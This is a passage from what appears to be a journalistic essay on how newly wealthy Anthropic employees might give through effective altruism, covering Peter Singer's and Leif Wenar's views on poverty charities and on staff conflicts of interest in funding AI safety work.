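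Shultz's account has a similar problem. He writes that Anthropic's newly rich staff include open effective altruists, people who are "hiding in plain sight" and others who are at least curious about the movement. These categories are so broad that an employee who denied being an effective altruist could be counted as a hidden one.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influenced many effective altruists, told Pollard that the new wealth is a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. GiveWell's top charities pay for malaria medicine, bed nets, vitamin supplements and vaccines, mostly for young children, who benefit regardless of who funds them. This is the easiest kind of giving for the donors to defend, because owning Anthropic shares gives them no reason to prefer one malaria charity to another.

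Wenar would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff used their money to improve their own industry, because they know more about it than almost anyone. He is much less sure that effective altruism's donor advisers know as much as they think. But the job that gave Anthropic's employees their expertise also gave them their shares, their colleagues and their optimism about the company. Their expertise may make them unusually good at telling promising safety experiments from useless ones, but these ties may also make them unusually bad at judging a group that thinks the whole company should stop.
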